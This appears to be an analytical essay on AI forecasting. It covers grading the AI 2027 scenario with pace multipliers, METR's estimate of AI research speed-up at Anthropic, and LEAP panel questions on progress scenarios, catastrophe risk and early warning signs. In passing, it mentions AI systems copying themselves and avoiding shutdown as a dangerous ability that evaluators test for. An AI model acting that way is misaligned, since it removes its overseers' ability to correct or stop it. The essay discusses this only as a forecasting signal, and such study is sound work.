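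The essay's advice depends much more on the arms race than on the spending, but a simple count of hits gives both claims the same weight. The count also leaves out claims that nobody can grade yet. Edison lists eight claims, of which three are on track and one is wrong, so the hit rate is 75% of the four that can be graded. The other four include AGI, rapid self-improvement and superintelligence, which are the main reasons people read the essay.

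*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, another assessment of the essay, calls its method of extrapolating computing power and efficiency "unusually well calibrated". Strictly, calibration requires probabilities, and a trend line without them can only be judged by how close it came to the results. The claim about AGI has the same problem, because Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. Edison plans to mark the claim wrong on 1 January 2028 if no AI system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering, and he has asked readers to help define that phrase in advance. But if Aschenbrenner meant a 40% chance, AGI's failure to arrive would give him a Brier score of 0.16, while if he meant 90%, the score would be 0.81.

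## How fast is reality moving compared with AI 2027?

During 2025, AI progressed at about 65% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, by its writers' estimate. They have since raised that figure, and in November 2026 they concluded that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the change comes from faster progress, and part from changes in what they measured and how they averaged it.

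### The pace multiplier

The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), came out in February 2026 and covers events up to the end of 2025. The method has four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how the future might go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the story or going in a different direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
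4. Expect the remaining events to come correspondingly sooner or later.

Step 3 produces the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For a quantity that rises steadily, a reader can work it out in either of two ways:

Pace = actual gain / predicted gain over the same period

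Pace = time the scenario allowed for a gain / time the gain really took

The first suits SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

By the end of the year, the best score was 80.9%. Systems had made 68% of the predicted gain in about three times the predicted time, so progress was about 0.23 times as fast as predicted. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark.

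The second formula suits company valuations. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The gain took six months instead of two or three, so reality moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, depending on the exact dates.

The multiplier measures the pace of real progress relative to AI 2027, not the forecast's accuracy. If AI 2027 is a fast scenario, as Scott Alexander suggested, the team should have expected a multiplier below 1.

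### Results for 2025

The table shows the main quantitative results. The 0.19 comes from the calculation above, and the other numbers in the last column are the team's.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 80% time horizon in coding | Two different curves | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
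| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Steady growth during 2025 | Year-end level about equal to the scenario's starting level | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted | Close to 1 |

AI 2027 predicted revenue much more accurately than the AI Digest survey did. The computing power used in the largest training runs may have grown more slowly than it predicted. The team's best guess is that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but companies disclose too little for the team to rule one out.

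### How the average changes the result

The team's overall figure of 65% is an average over categories such as computing power and revenue. The averages it calculated this way ranged from 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mainly from computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven had an average pace of exactly 1, the other eight would need an average of only 0.53 to produce the overall mean:

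(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 0.53

In that case, "75% of the predicted pace" would mean that companies bought computers on schedule while almost everything else moved at half the predicted speed.

AI Futures Project preferred the average over categories because its main uncertainty is how capable an AI system will be for a given amount of computing power. Benchmarks and time horizons measure capability more directly. This is a good reason, and it led the team to publish the less flattering number. But the average weights the categories equally whether or not they are equally important, so the 65% figure depends partly on a judgement about what should count.

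### Two versions of the time-horizon prediction

The result for time horizons depends on which curve represents *AI 2027*. The team's April 2025 model simulated many possible paths for AI progress, and the team picked a central one from those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of that path. The team had also published a graph with a steeper curve, which contained an error, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

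The 1.04 figure is better for judging whether the team's reasoning was on track, but 0.66 is better for judging whether readers got an accurate picture in April 2025, because they saw the faulty graph. The team has since built a better model and says that model's predictions would have given a pace between the two.

Even the 1.04 is little help in judging 2026, because the curve becomes much steeper, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of that year. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's list was 1.5 hours. Keeping up with the curve would have required at least an 80-fold increase during 2026, or a doubling at least every two months. METR's recent measurements imply a doubling about every three and a half months.

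In its newer model, the team drew a second curve by hand to match the speed of *AI 2027*. That curve reaches about a year by the end of 2026, roughly 17 times as long as three working weeks, so the scenario's prediction for this date depends heavily on which model is used.

### The dispute over research uplift

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, had the lowest pace of any category in the February grading. It is probably the most important category, because the story's events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research.

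After the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR published an experiment in which open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The team then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wrote that uplift had grown significantly during 2025, and that the scenario was arguably judged "unfairly harshly" by this result. The wrong starting value was part of the forecast, so it makes sense to count it as an error, but it calls for a different correction than slow growth would. If uplift is growing as fast as predicted from a lower starting level, events are running about eight months late rather than at 17% of the predicted speed.

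The pace multiplier can't distinguish a delay from slow progress. Suppose a process runs at exactly the predicted speed but starts eight months late.

| Months since the scenario came out | Months of progress made | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.75 |

The apparent pace rises even though nothing has sped up. This could explain some of the later increases in the team's overall figure.

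Uplift is also hard to measure. Estimates of coding uplift from Anthropic's technical staff had a median of 2x in one survey and a geometric mean of 4x in another, in April 2026. METR's follow-up experiment found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Faster coding doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

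### Turning pace into dates

In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027. These dates are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's speed, they become:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

This is the team's "late-2027 to mid-2029". The other averages from the February grading give different dates.

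| Pace | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest average over categories) | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 (the team's summary) | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the first date by almost a year and the second by about a year and a half. Single categories give far more extreme results. AI would fully automate programming in December 2026 at the pace of time horizons alone (1.04), and in 2035 at the pace of uplift alone (0.17).

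All these calculations assume that real progress keeps the same speed relative to the story. That is a strong assumption, because progress in the story speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over more of the research. If this feedback is weaker in reality, the relative speed will fall when it matters most, and the results for 2025 can't show whether that will happen.

AI Futures Project adjusted the dates for one such change, an expected slowdown in the growth of training computation and the number of human researchers. It first set its model to match the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Including AI's help in designing better computer hardware, which the model leaves out, would make the dates earlier.

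The writers' own forecasts differed from these dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### Descriptions without numbers

The team judged most of the story's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. The team considered this correct and cited OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, whose launch announcement showed it booking a trip. It also judged the prediction about programming agents fairly accurate, because Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. In the story, people use these agents through Slack or Teams, which the team noted was not especially common in reality.

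AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about the leading company's advantage. Its rivals are three to nine months behind in the scenario, while the team estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The team also admitted that it was easy to correctly describe companies training models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, because they already did so when the scenario came out.

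Some readers thought the grades were too generous. One pointed out that several of them concern Agent-1, the story's AI system of late 2025. The team's graph seemed to give Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any real system, so the reader asked how predictions about it could be mostly correct. Another reader disputed the "on track" grade for AI's ability to help with biological weapons. The team had relied on the higher risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to their models, but this reader replied that these were partly precautions and that there was much less evidence that AI helps people with laboratory work.

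Another disagreement came from vague wording. The story says developers frequently update their models, and a reader who had imagined daily or weekly updates gave it a B or B−. AI Futures Project replied that such continual learning doesn't begin in the story until early 2027. Both readings fit the word "frequently", so the grade depends on which one the grader chooses.

In August 2026 the team graded the chapters for early and mid-2026. It considered the first, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The second, "China Wakes Up", seemed "more of a miss", because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. That chapter also puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the gap at about seven months, while a forum copy of the same post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives four. Both versions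 call the prediction "basically right" despite the different figures, so it isn't a demanding test.

The missing Chinese project also raises a problem with step 3 of the method. A pace multiplier makes sense only if the Chinese government eventually merges its AI companies, but later than the scenario predicts. If it never does, the scenario is wrong about the event itself and not just its timing. Nobody can yet tell which is the case.

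### Revisions during 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality was moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo's estimate was about 75%. They calculated that AI would fully automate programming in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The August figure isn't directly comparable with February's. The team dropped its oldest predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified, which had a very low pace. It also dropped the predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had come true on time, so the two changes partly cancel out. The team now estimated uplift separately for public AI systems and for those companies use internally, and it left out the budget of the story's Chinese company because it had too little information.

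The worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which had not risen at all according to a survey. The team suspected that it had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader answered that people who follow AI closely mostly hear from others who do the same, so the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. The team agreed about the survey, but argued that public attention doesn't make AI systems improve faster or slower, so it may not belong in an estimate of when they will reach some level. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated overall pace.

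The writers' forecasts also changed, though mostly for other reasons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. By August his median was November 2027, but only one month of that second change came from the grading of *AI 2027*. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, so the three forecasts spanned more than two years even though the forecasters agreed on the pace.

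### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

*AI 2027* also has figures for the end of 2026, which give a more current comparison.

| Quantity | Scenario, end of 2026 | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | Anthropic above $65 billion by August |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | OpenAI at $852 billion in spring |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9x | About 1.7x for all AI progress at Anthropic, by the team's calculation |

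Revenue is ahead of the scenario. Anthropic had passed the year-end figure at least four months early.

Valuations were harder to compare while the leading companies were private. In the scenario, the leading company is worth about $1 trillion in April 2026. OpenAI's last official valuation was below that, but unofficial trades in its shares and Anthropic's valued both companies at slightly more, so Lifland called valuations about on trend. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, so at least one of the companies now has a public market price.

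The scenario's 1.9x uplift covers only software research, while the 1.7x covers all progress, including progress from buying more computers. If half of all progress came from software and AI sped up nothing else, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7x, which would put reality ahead of the scenario.

### Did the story fall behind events in November?

The 1.7x is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its AI systems were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

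Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. If events had reached the scenario's 24th month by November 2026, 19 months after its release, the pace on this measure would be 24 / 19, or about 1.26. The February grading had put the pace of uplift at 0.17.

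The result surprised the team. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Such a result should make people doubt the forecasting model, the measurement or both, and Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

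They supported the new date with several extrapolations, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these rely on data from Anthropic, so they aren't several independent pieces of evidence.

Outsiders can't check the most important data. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Even if METR is right, the uncertainty is wide. If progress had sped up by only 1.3x, AI's share would be about 1.2x, and the five-month lead over the scenario would probably disappear.

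Some other people who follow the subject support this view. Before its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already crossed it, though she works at METR and had seen only the public version of the report. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in publicly released models, apart from one jump, and becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased ones. He accepts METR's findings, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

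In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He finds that the tasks AI systems complete in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in the scenario.

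Naam and METR could both be right. METR's estimate uses scores from well-specified tests at Anthropic, while Naam looked at messier work at other companies and used little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. Test scores can improve quickly while ordinary research tasks remain difficult. The research tasks matter more for the story's events in 2027, because AI has to do the whole job before it can replace researchers. METR's finding is still hard to dismiss, because it measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and AI-assisted research is supposed to speed up that improvement.

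### Can the writers grade themselves fairly?

The February grading doesn't look like an attempt to get a good result, though the team has an obvious interest in one. The team reported that progress was behind schedule, chose the lower average, pointed out the faulty graph and published a spreadsheet of its estimates. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the predictions for mid-2025, was more favourable. It found that events were about one month behind after five months, a pace of roughly 0.8, and that almost everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. The review was too generous about SWE-bench Verified, where no system had reached 85% even by the end of the year.

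The greater problem is that the team made many choices after seeing the results. It decided which predictions to drop, which version of the time-horizon curve to use and what uplift had been at the start. Each decision is defensible, but together they could change the estimate of the overall pace by more than the difference between 65% and 75%. Uplift is the most sensitive to such choices because the team supplied both the prediction and the estimate of what happened.

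An independent grader could remove much of this freedom by fixing the list of predictions, the sources and the averaging method before looking at any outcomes. This would be easy for the end-2026 revenue and valuation figures, but for uplift it would require companies to publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

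## Can a whole scenario be given a probability?

A pace multiplier measures how quickly events are following a scenario, but planners also want to know how likely the scenario was in the first place. The probability of a detailed scenario is usually close to zero, because each extra detail lowers the chance that all of them come true. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* instead asked about three broad descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

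| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
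| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as well as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if using it costs no more than a professional's salary and the results are about as reliable as a professional's.

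In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario fits best. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

### Why ask what a panel will say?

No statistic will show which description fits 2030 best, so if the organisers had asked panelists for their own probability of each scenario, they would have had no outcome to score the answers against. Intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a panel later says, provides that outcome. In 2030 the organisers can ask panelists to choose a scenario and compare the votes with the predictions. They will have to reconvene the panel, because they plan to run the surveys only until 2028.

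They can then reward accuracy with an ordinary scoring rule. If a panelist predicts a share r and the actual share is s, her squared error is (r − s)². Her expected error is lowest if she reports the average of the shares she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for dates after 2030, doesn't require a long wait because it uses the other participants' current opinions. The LEAP panelists of 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then, although they may still misjudge it.

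### A share of votes is not a probability

In November 2025, the organisers reported a 23% "chance" of rapid progress and a 28% "chance" of slow progress. But the panelists had predicted each scenario's share of a vote, which is different from its chance of winning. For example, if a pollster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning.

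Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 51% chance that AI will unmistakably surpass people at everything by the end of 2030, in which case every panelist would choose "rapid". She thinks there is a 49% chance that AI will hardly improve, in which case none would. She could answer 51%, which is her probability for the rapid scenario, or 100%, which is the most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid". The better answer depends on how the organisers score it.

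| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

According to a critic who discussed the question with them, the organisers use squared error, which favours an answer of 51%. But another panelist might also answer 51% because he is certain that AI will end up on the border between moderate and rapid progress and that the panel will split 49 to 51, although he expects a completely different world.

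Even a panelist who understands the scoring perfectly will rarely report her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she puts it at 23%. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer is:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

This 36% is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for "rapid" in 2030. It is well above her probability of rapid progress.

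Few panelists probably made such calculations. The question ran to about three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. The 23% may therefore be an average of predicted vote shares and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

LEAP's researchers defended the question on three grounds. First, they wanted to learn which groups forecast accurately, which they couldn't learn from opinions that can't be scored. Second, they trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. A stubborn panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still make a useful prediction of what the others would say. Third, they argued that the mistake barely affected their paper because each of its five main findings had several pieces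 of evidence behind it.

The first two arguments are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. The third is mostly right, since this was one of 18 questions. But it was also the result the researchers used to contrast experts' views with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level AI by 2026–2029, so readers were likely to quote it. By early December 2025 the researchers had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

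### Asking for the probability of a verdict

Asking for the probability of an event is better. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios but asked how likely each was to be the panel's most common choice. LEAP included a shorter version of the paper's survey in February 2026. The table gives the median answers, which need not add up to 100%.

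| Scenario | Experts in the original survey | LEAP experts | LEAP superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| Rapid | 10% | 20% | 15% |

LEAP's experts gave rapid progress twice the probability that experts in the original survey did. LEAP's smaller share of economists (23%, compared with 57% in the original survey) doesn't explain the difference, because the median economist also answered 10% in the original survey and 20% in LEAP. The dates may matter more, since the original survey began in October 2025 and LEAP's began in February 2026, after several months of further progress. Karger and colleagues also showed their respondents the average answers to the 2025 question, which may have influenced them.

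Panelists can still expect the panel's future verdict to be wrong. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of judging wrongly whether or not it happens, should answer 28%.

LEAP's question about AGI has the same feature. Panelists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI for this purpose as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen and, if it did, a median year of 2050.

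The overall chance that the panel agrees by 2050 is 40% rather than 50%, because there is an 80% chance that it ever agrees and, if it does, an even chance that it does so by 2050. The experts' median year for a 75% chance of agreement, again if it ever comes, was 2065, which implies that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The date also refers to the panel's agreement, not to AGI itself, and agreement could come years after the first system that meets the definition.

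### Futures outside the three scenarios

The choice of scenarios also drew criticism. Even the slow scenario is ambitious. One critic put the chance that AI will have the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000, and pointed out that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A LEAP researcher replied that others had complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

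The criticism now looks weak for software. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of about 12 hours is longer than the 8-hour jobs in the slow scenario, though it was measured on a particular set of test tasks. The criticism is stronger for household robots. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have led respondents to treat it as the minimum to expect.

Panelists choose whichever scenario fits best, so "slow" also includes a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025, and "rapid" includes one with AI far beyond what the scenario describes. Their answers therefore don't show how likely experts think either extreme is. LEAP's researchers said they had not designed the question to measure this and agreed to add the words "best matching" when they reported the results.

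Progress could also be uneven. If AI wrote prize-winning novels while robots still struggled with dishwashers, some panelists might choose "rapid" because of the novels and others "slow" because of the robots. The most common choice might be "moderate", although that would not describe progress in either writing or robotics.

### What would happen if a scenario came true?

A conditional forecast takes a scenario as given and asks for the probability of something else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such forecasts from a LEAP survey in May and June 2026. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

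| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the risk is about 12 times as high by 2030 and five times as high by the later dates. The first ratio is less reliable, because estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

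Experts also expected rapid progress to increase harms that are less extreme. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

If the scenarios cover every possibility, a reader can combine conditional forecasts into an overall probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

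Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.1 × (10% − 2%), or 0.8 percentage points, to the overall risk by 2100. Errors of a few points in the scenario probabilities therefore matter less here than disagreements about how dangerous each scenario would be.

Knowing whether AI progress will be rapid would only slightly reduce experts' uncertainty about economic growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median expert forecast US growth of 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2030 under slow progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. But the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for only about 5% of the total variance of the experts' forecasts. The rest was variance within the scenarios.

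This is partly because the growth period ends at the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. For growth from 2045 to 2050, the scenarios again explained only about 5% of the variance, perhaps because some respondents expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in any case.

Conditional forecasts also don't show what causes what. A world with rapid progress may also be one where governments chose not to regulate AI, and the lack of regulation could itself raise the risk of catastrophe. So if a government slowed progress by law, the risk might not fall to the level experts estimated for slow progress.

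A more precise condition can still be ambiguous. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about the effects of AI progress becoming three times as fast. They defined progress by "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind AI systems that also counts improvements in algorithms. The signs of upheaval they chose were unprecedented rises or falls in world energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Some participants' written reasons still suggested they had understood the terms differently.

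### Breaking a scenario into early signs

Forecasters can ask about events that would make a scenario more or less likely instead of judging the whole scenario. A set of such questions about one scenario is called a question cluster. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, started with four scenarios for 2030 and worked out indicators and forecasting questions from them. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

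Forecasters can score each question in a cluster separately and use the answers to update the odds of the scenario. Suppose a scenario has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a sign is three times as likely to appear when the scenario is coming true as when it isn't, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second sign of the same strength would raise them to 9 to 4, or about 69%, but only if the two signs are independent given whether the scenario is coming true. Two closely related benchmark scores should count as little more than one sign.

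Forecasters also need to know which signs are worth asking about. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

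The researchers measured a sign's value by how much a person expected to learn from it. One way to calculate this uses the log score. An honest forecaster with probability p expects a penalty of:

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Let q be the probability that the sign appears, p₁ her probability of the catastrophe if it does, and p₀ her probability if it doesn't. Then:

Value of the sign = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

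In the institute's two examples, each person sees a 20% chance that a sign will appear, but the sign is different for each person.

| | Probability now | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The worried participant's expected penalty falls from 0.562 to 0.533. Perfect knowledge would reduce it to zero, so the sign is worth about 5% as much. By the same calculation, the sceptic's sign is worth about 9%. These results match the institute's finding that at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as knowing the answer.

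The two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the current one. For the worried participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Organisers can use this to find inconsistent answers, because a person who expects every outcome to make her more worried should already be more worried.

A sign can also be valuable because it brings two people's forecasts closer together, but only if they disagree about how likely the sign is. Suppose a worried person's forecast is 25% and a sceptic's is 1%, a gap of 24 percentage points.

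| | Chance of the sign | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap would be 34.5 points if the sign appeared and 14.5 if it didn't. The worried person expects a gap of 22.5 points on average, and the sceptic expects 16.5, because each thinks the other is more likely to be surprised. If they agreed on the chance of the sign, each person's expected future estimate would equal their present one, and the expected gap could not shrink.

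The best sign of this kind in the institute's project was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer was expected to reduce a 22.7-point disagreement about 2100 by only 1.2 points, about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were even weaker signs. This suggests that even a well-chosen cluster of questions for 2030 would leave most of the disagreement about 2100 unresolved. However, the project had only 22 participants and did not measure how the signs were related.

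### Why most conditional forecasts can never be scored

A conditional tree arranges signs in sequence. Forecasters estimate the probability of the first sign, then the probability of the second in each case, if the first appears and if it doesn't, and so on. Each path through the tree is a simple scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the scenario's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has used this method with AI experts to look for the signs that would reveal most about AI risk.

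A tree can give a scenario a probability, but only the forecasts on the path that events take can be scored. A tree with three yes-or-no signs needs seven forecasts, of which three can be scored. A tree with ten signs needs 1,023, of which only ten can be scored. Likewise, if the panel of 2030 chooses "moderate", nobody can score LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. A cluster of ten questions without conditions would produce ten scores whatever happened.

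A forecaster still does best by answering honestly when organisers score only the path that occurs, because her answers on the other paths don't affect her score. But she has little reason to think hard about a scenario she considers 5% likely, because organisers will probably never score her answer.

Even when a forecast assumes the rate of progress that actually occurs, its score may be weak evidence of skill, because every low probability of catastrophe gets a nearly perfect Brier score if no catastrophe happens. The claim that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five is even harder to test, because progress to 2030 can't be both slow and rapid.

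Intersubjective resolution adds another difficulty because the outcome may influence which scenario the panel chooses. After a disaster involving AI, panelists might be more likely to call progress "rapid". Disasters would then appear linked to rapid progress partly because of how the panel voted. Organisers can avoid this by using a published measurement as the condition, such as a benchmark score on a date before the outcome.

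## What does a story add to a set of probabilities, and what does it distort?

A cluster of forecasting questions can show whether a scenario is becoming more likely, but somebody has to think of the questions first. Scenario writers say stories help with this. Critics reply that stories also make events seem more likely than they are, a claim psychologists have tested in experiments.

### What writers learn by writing

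Kokotajlo told Collier that he encourages everybody to make ordinary probability forecasts and sees scenarios as a complement to them, not a substitute. He said that writing out every step can change a writer's mind in either direction, because a possibility that sounded crazy may turn out to need only sensible steps, and an expected one may have plot holes that the writer can't fix.

The *AI 2027* team ran into plot holes when writing their hopeful ending. Lifland said on AXRP that they tried to write a version in which a slowdown of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe but things still ended well. They couldn't make the government behaviour this required seem realistic, so the published ending depends partly on luck. Someone who only assigned probabilities to "the company slows down" and "humans stay in control" might never have noticed how hard it was to get from the first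 to the second. Still, a team's failure to imagine a good ending is weak evidence that none is possible.

Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody had asked. Kokotajlo's example is the passage on "chatbot class consciousness" in *What 2026 looks like*. By 2026 in the story, people ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. Kokotajlo had to decide how the chatbots would answer, and he says he thought of the question only when he reached that part. In the story, some companies try to stop chatbots from claiming to have feelings, but users find the result boring, and chatbots learn to talk about their pains, pleasures and hopes for the world.

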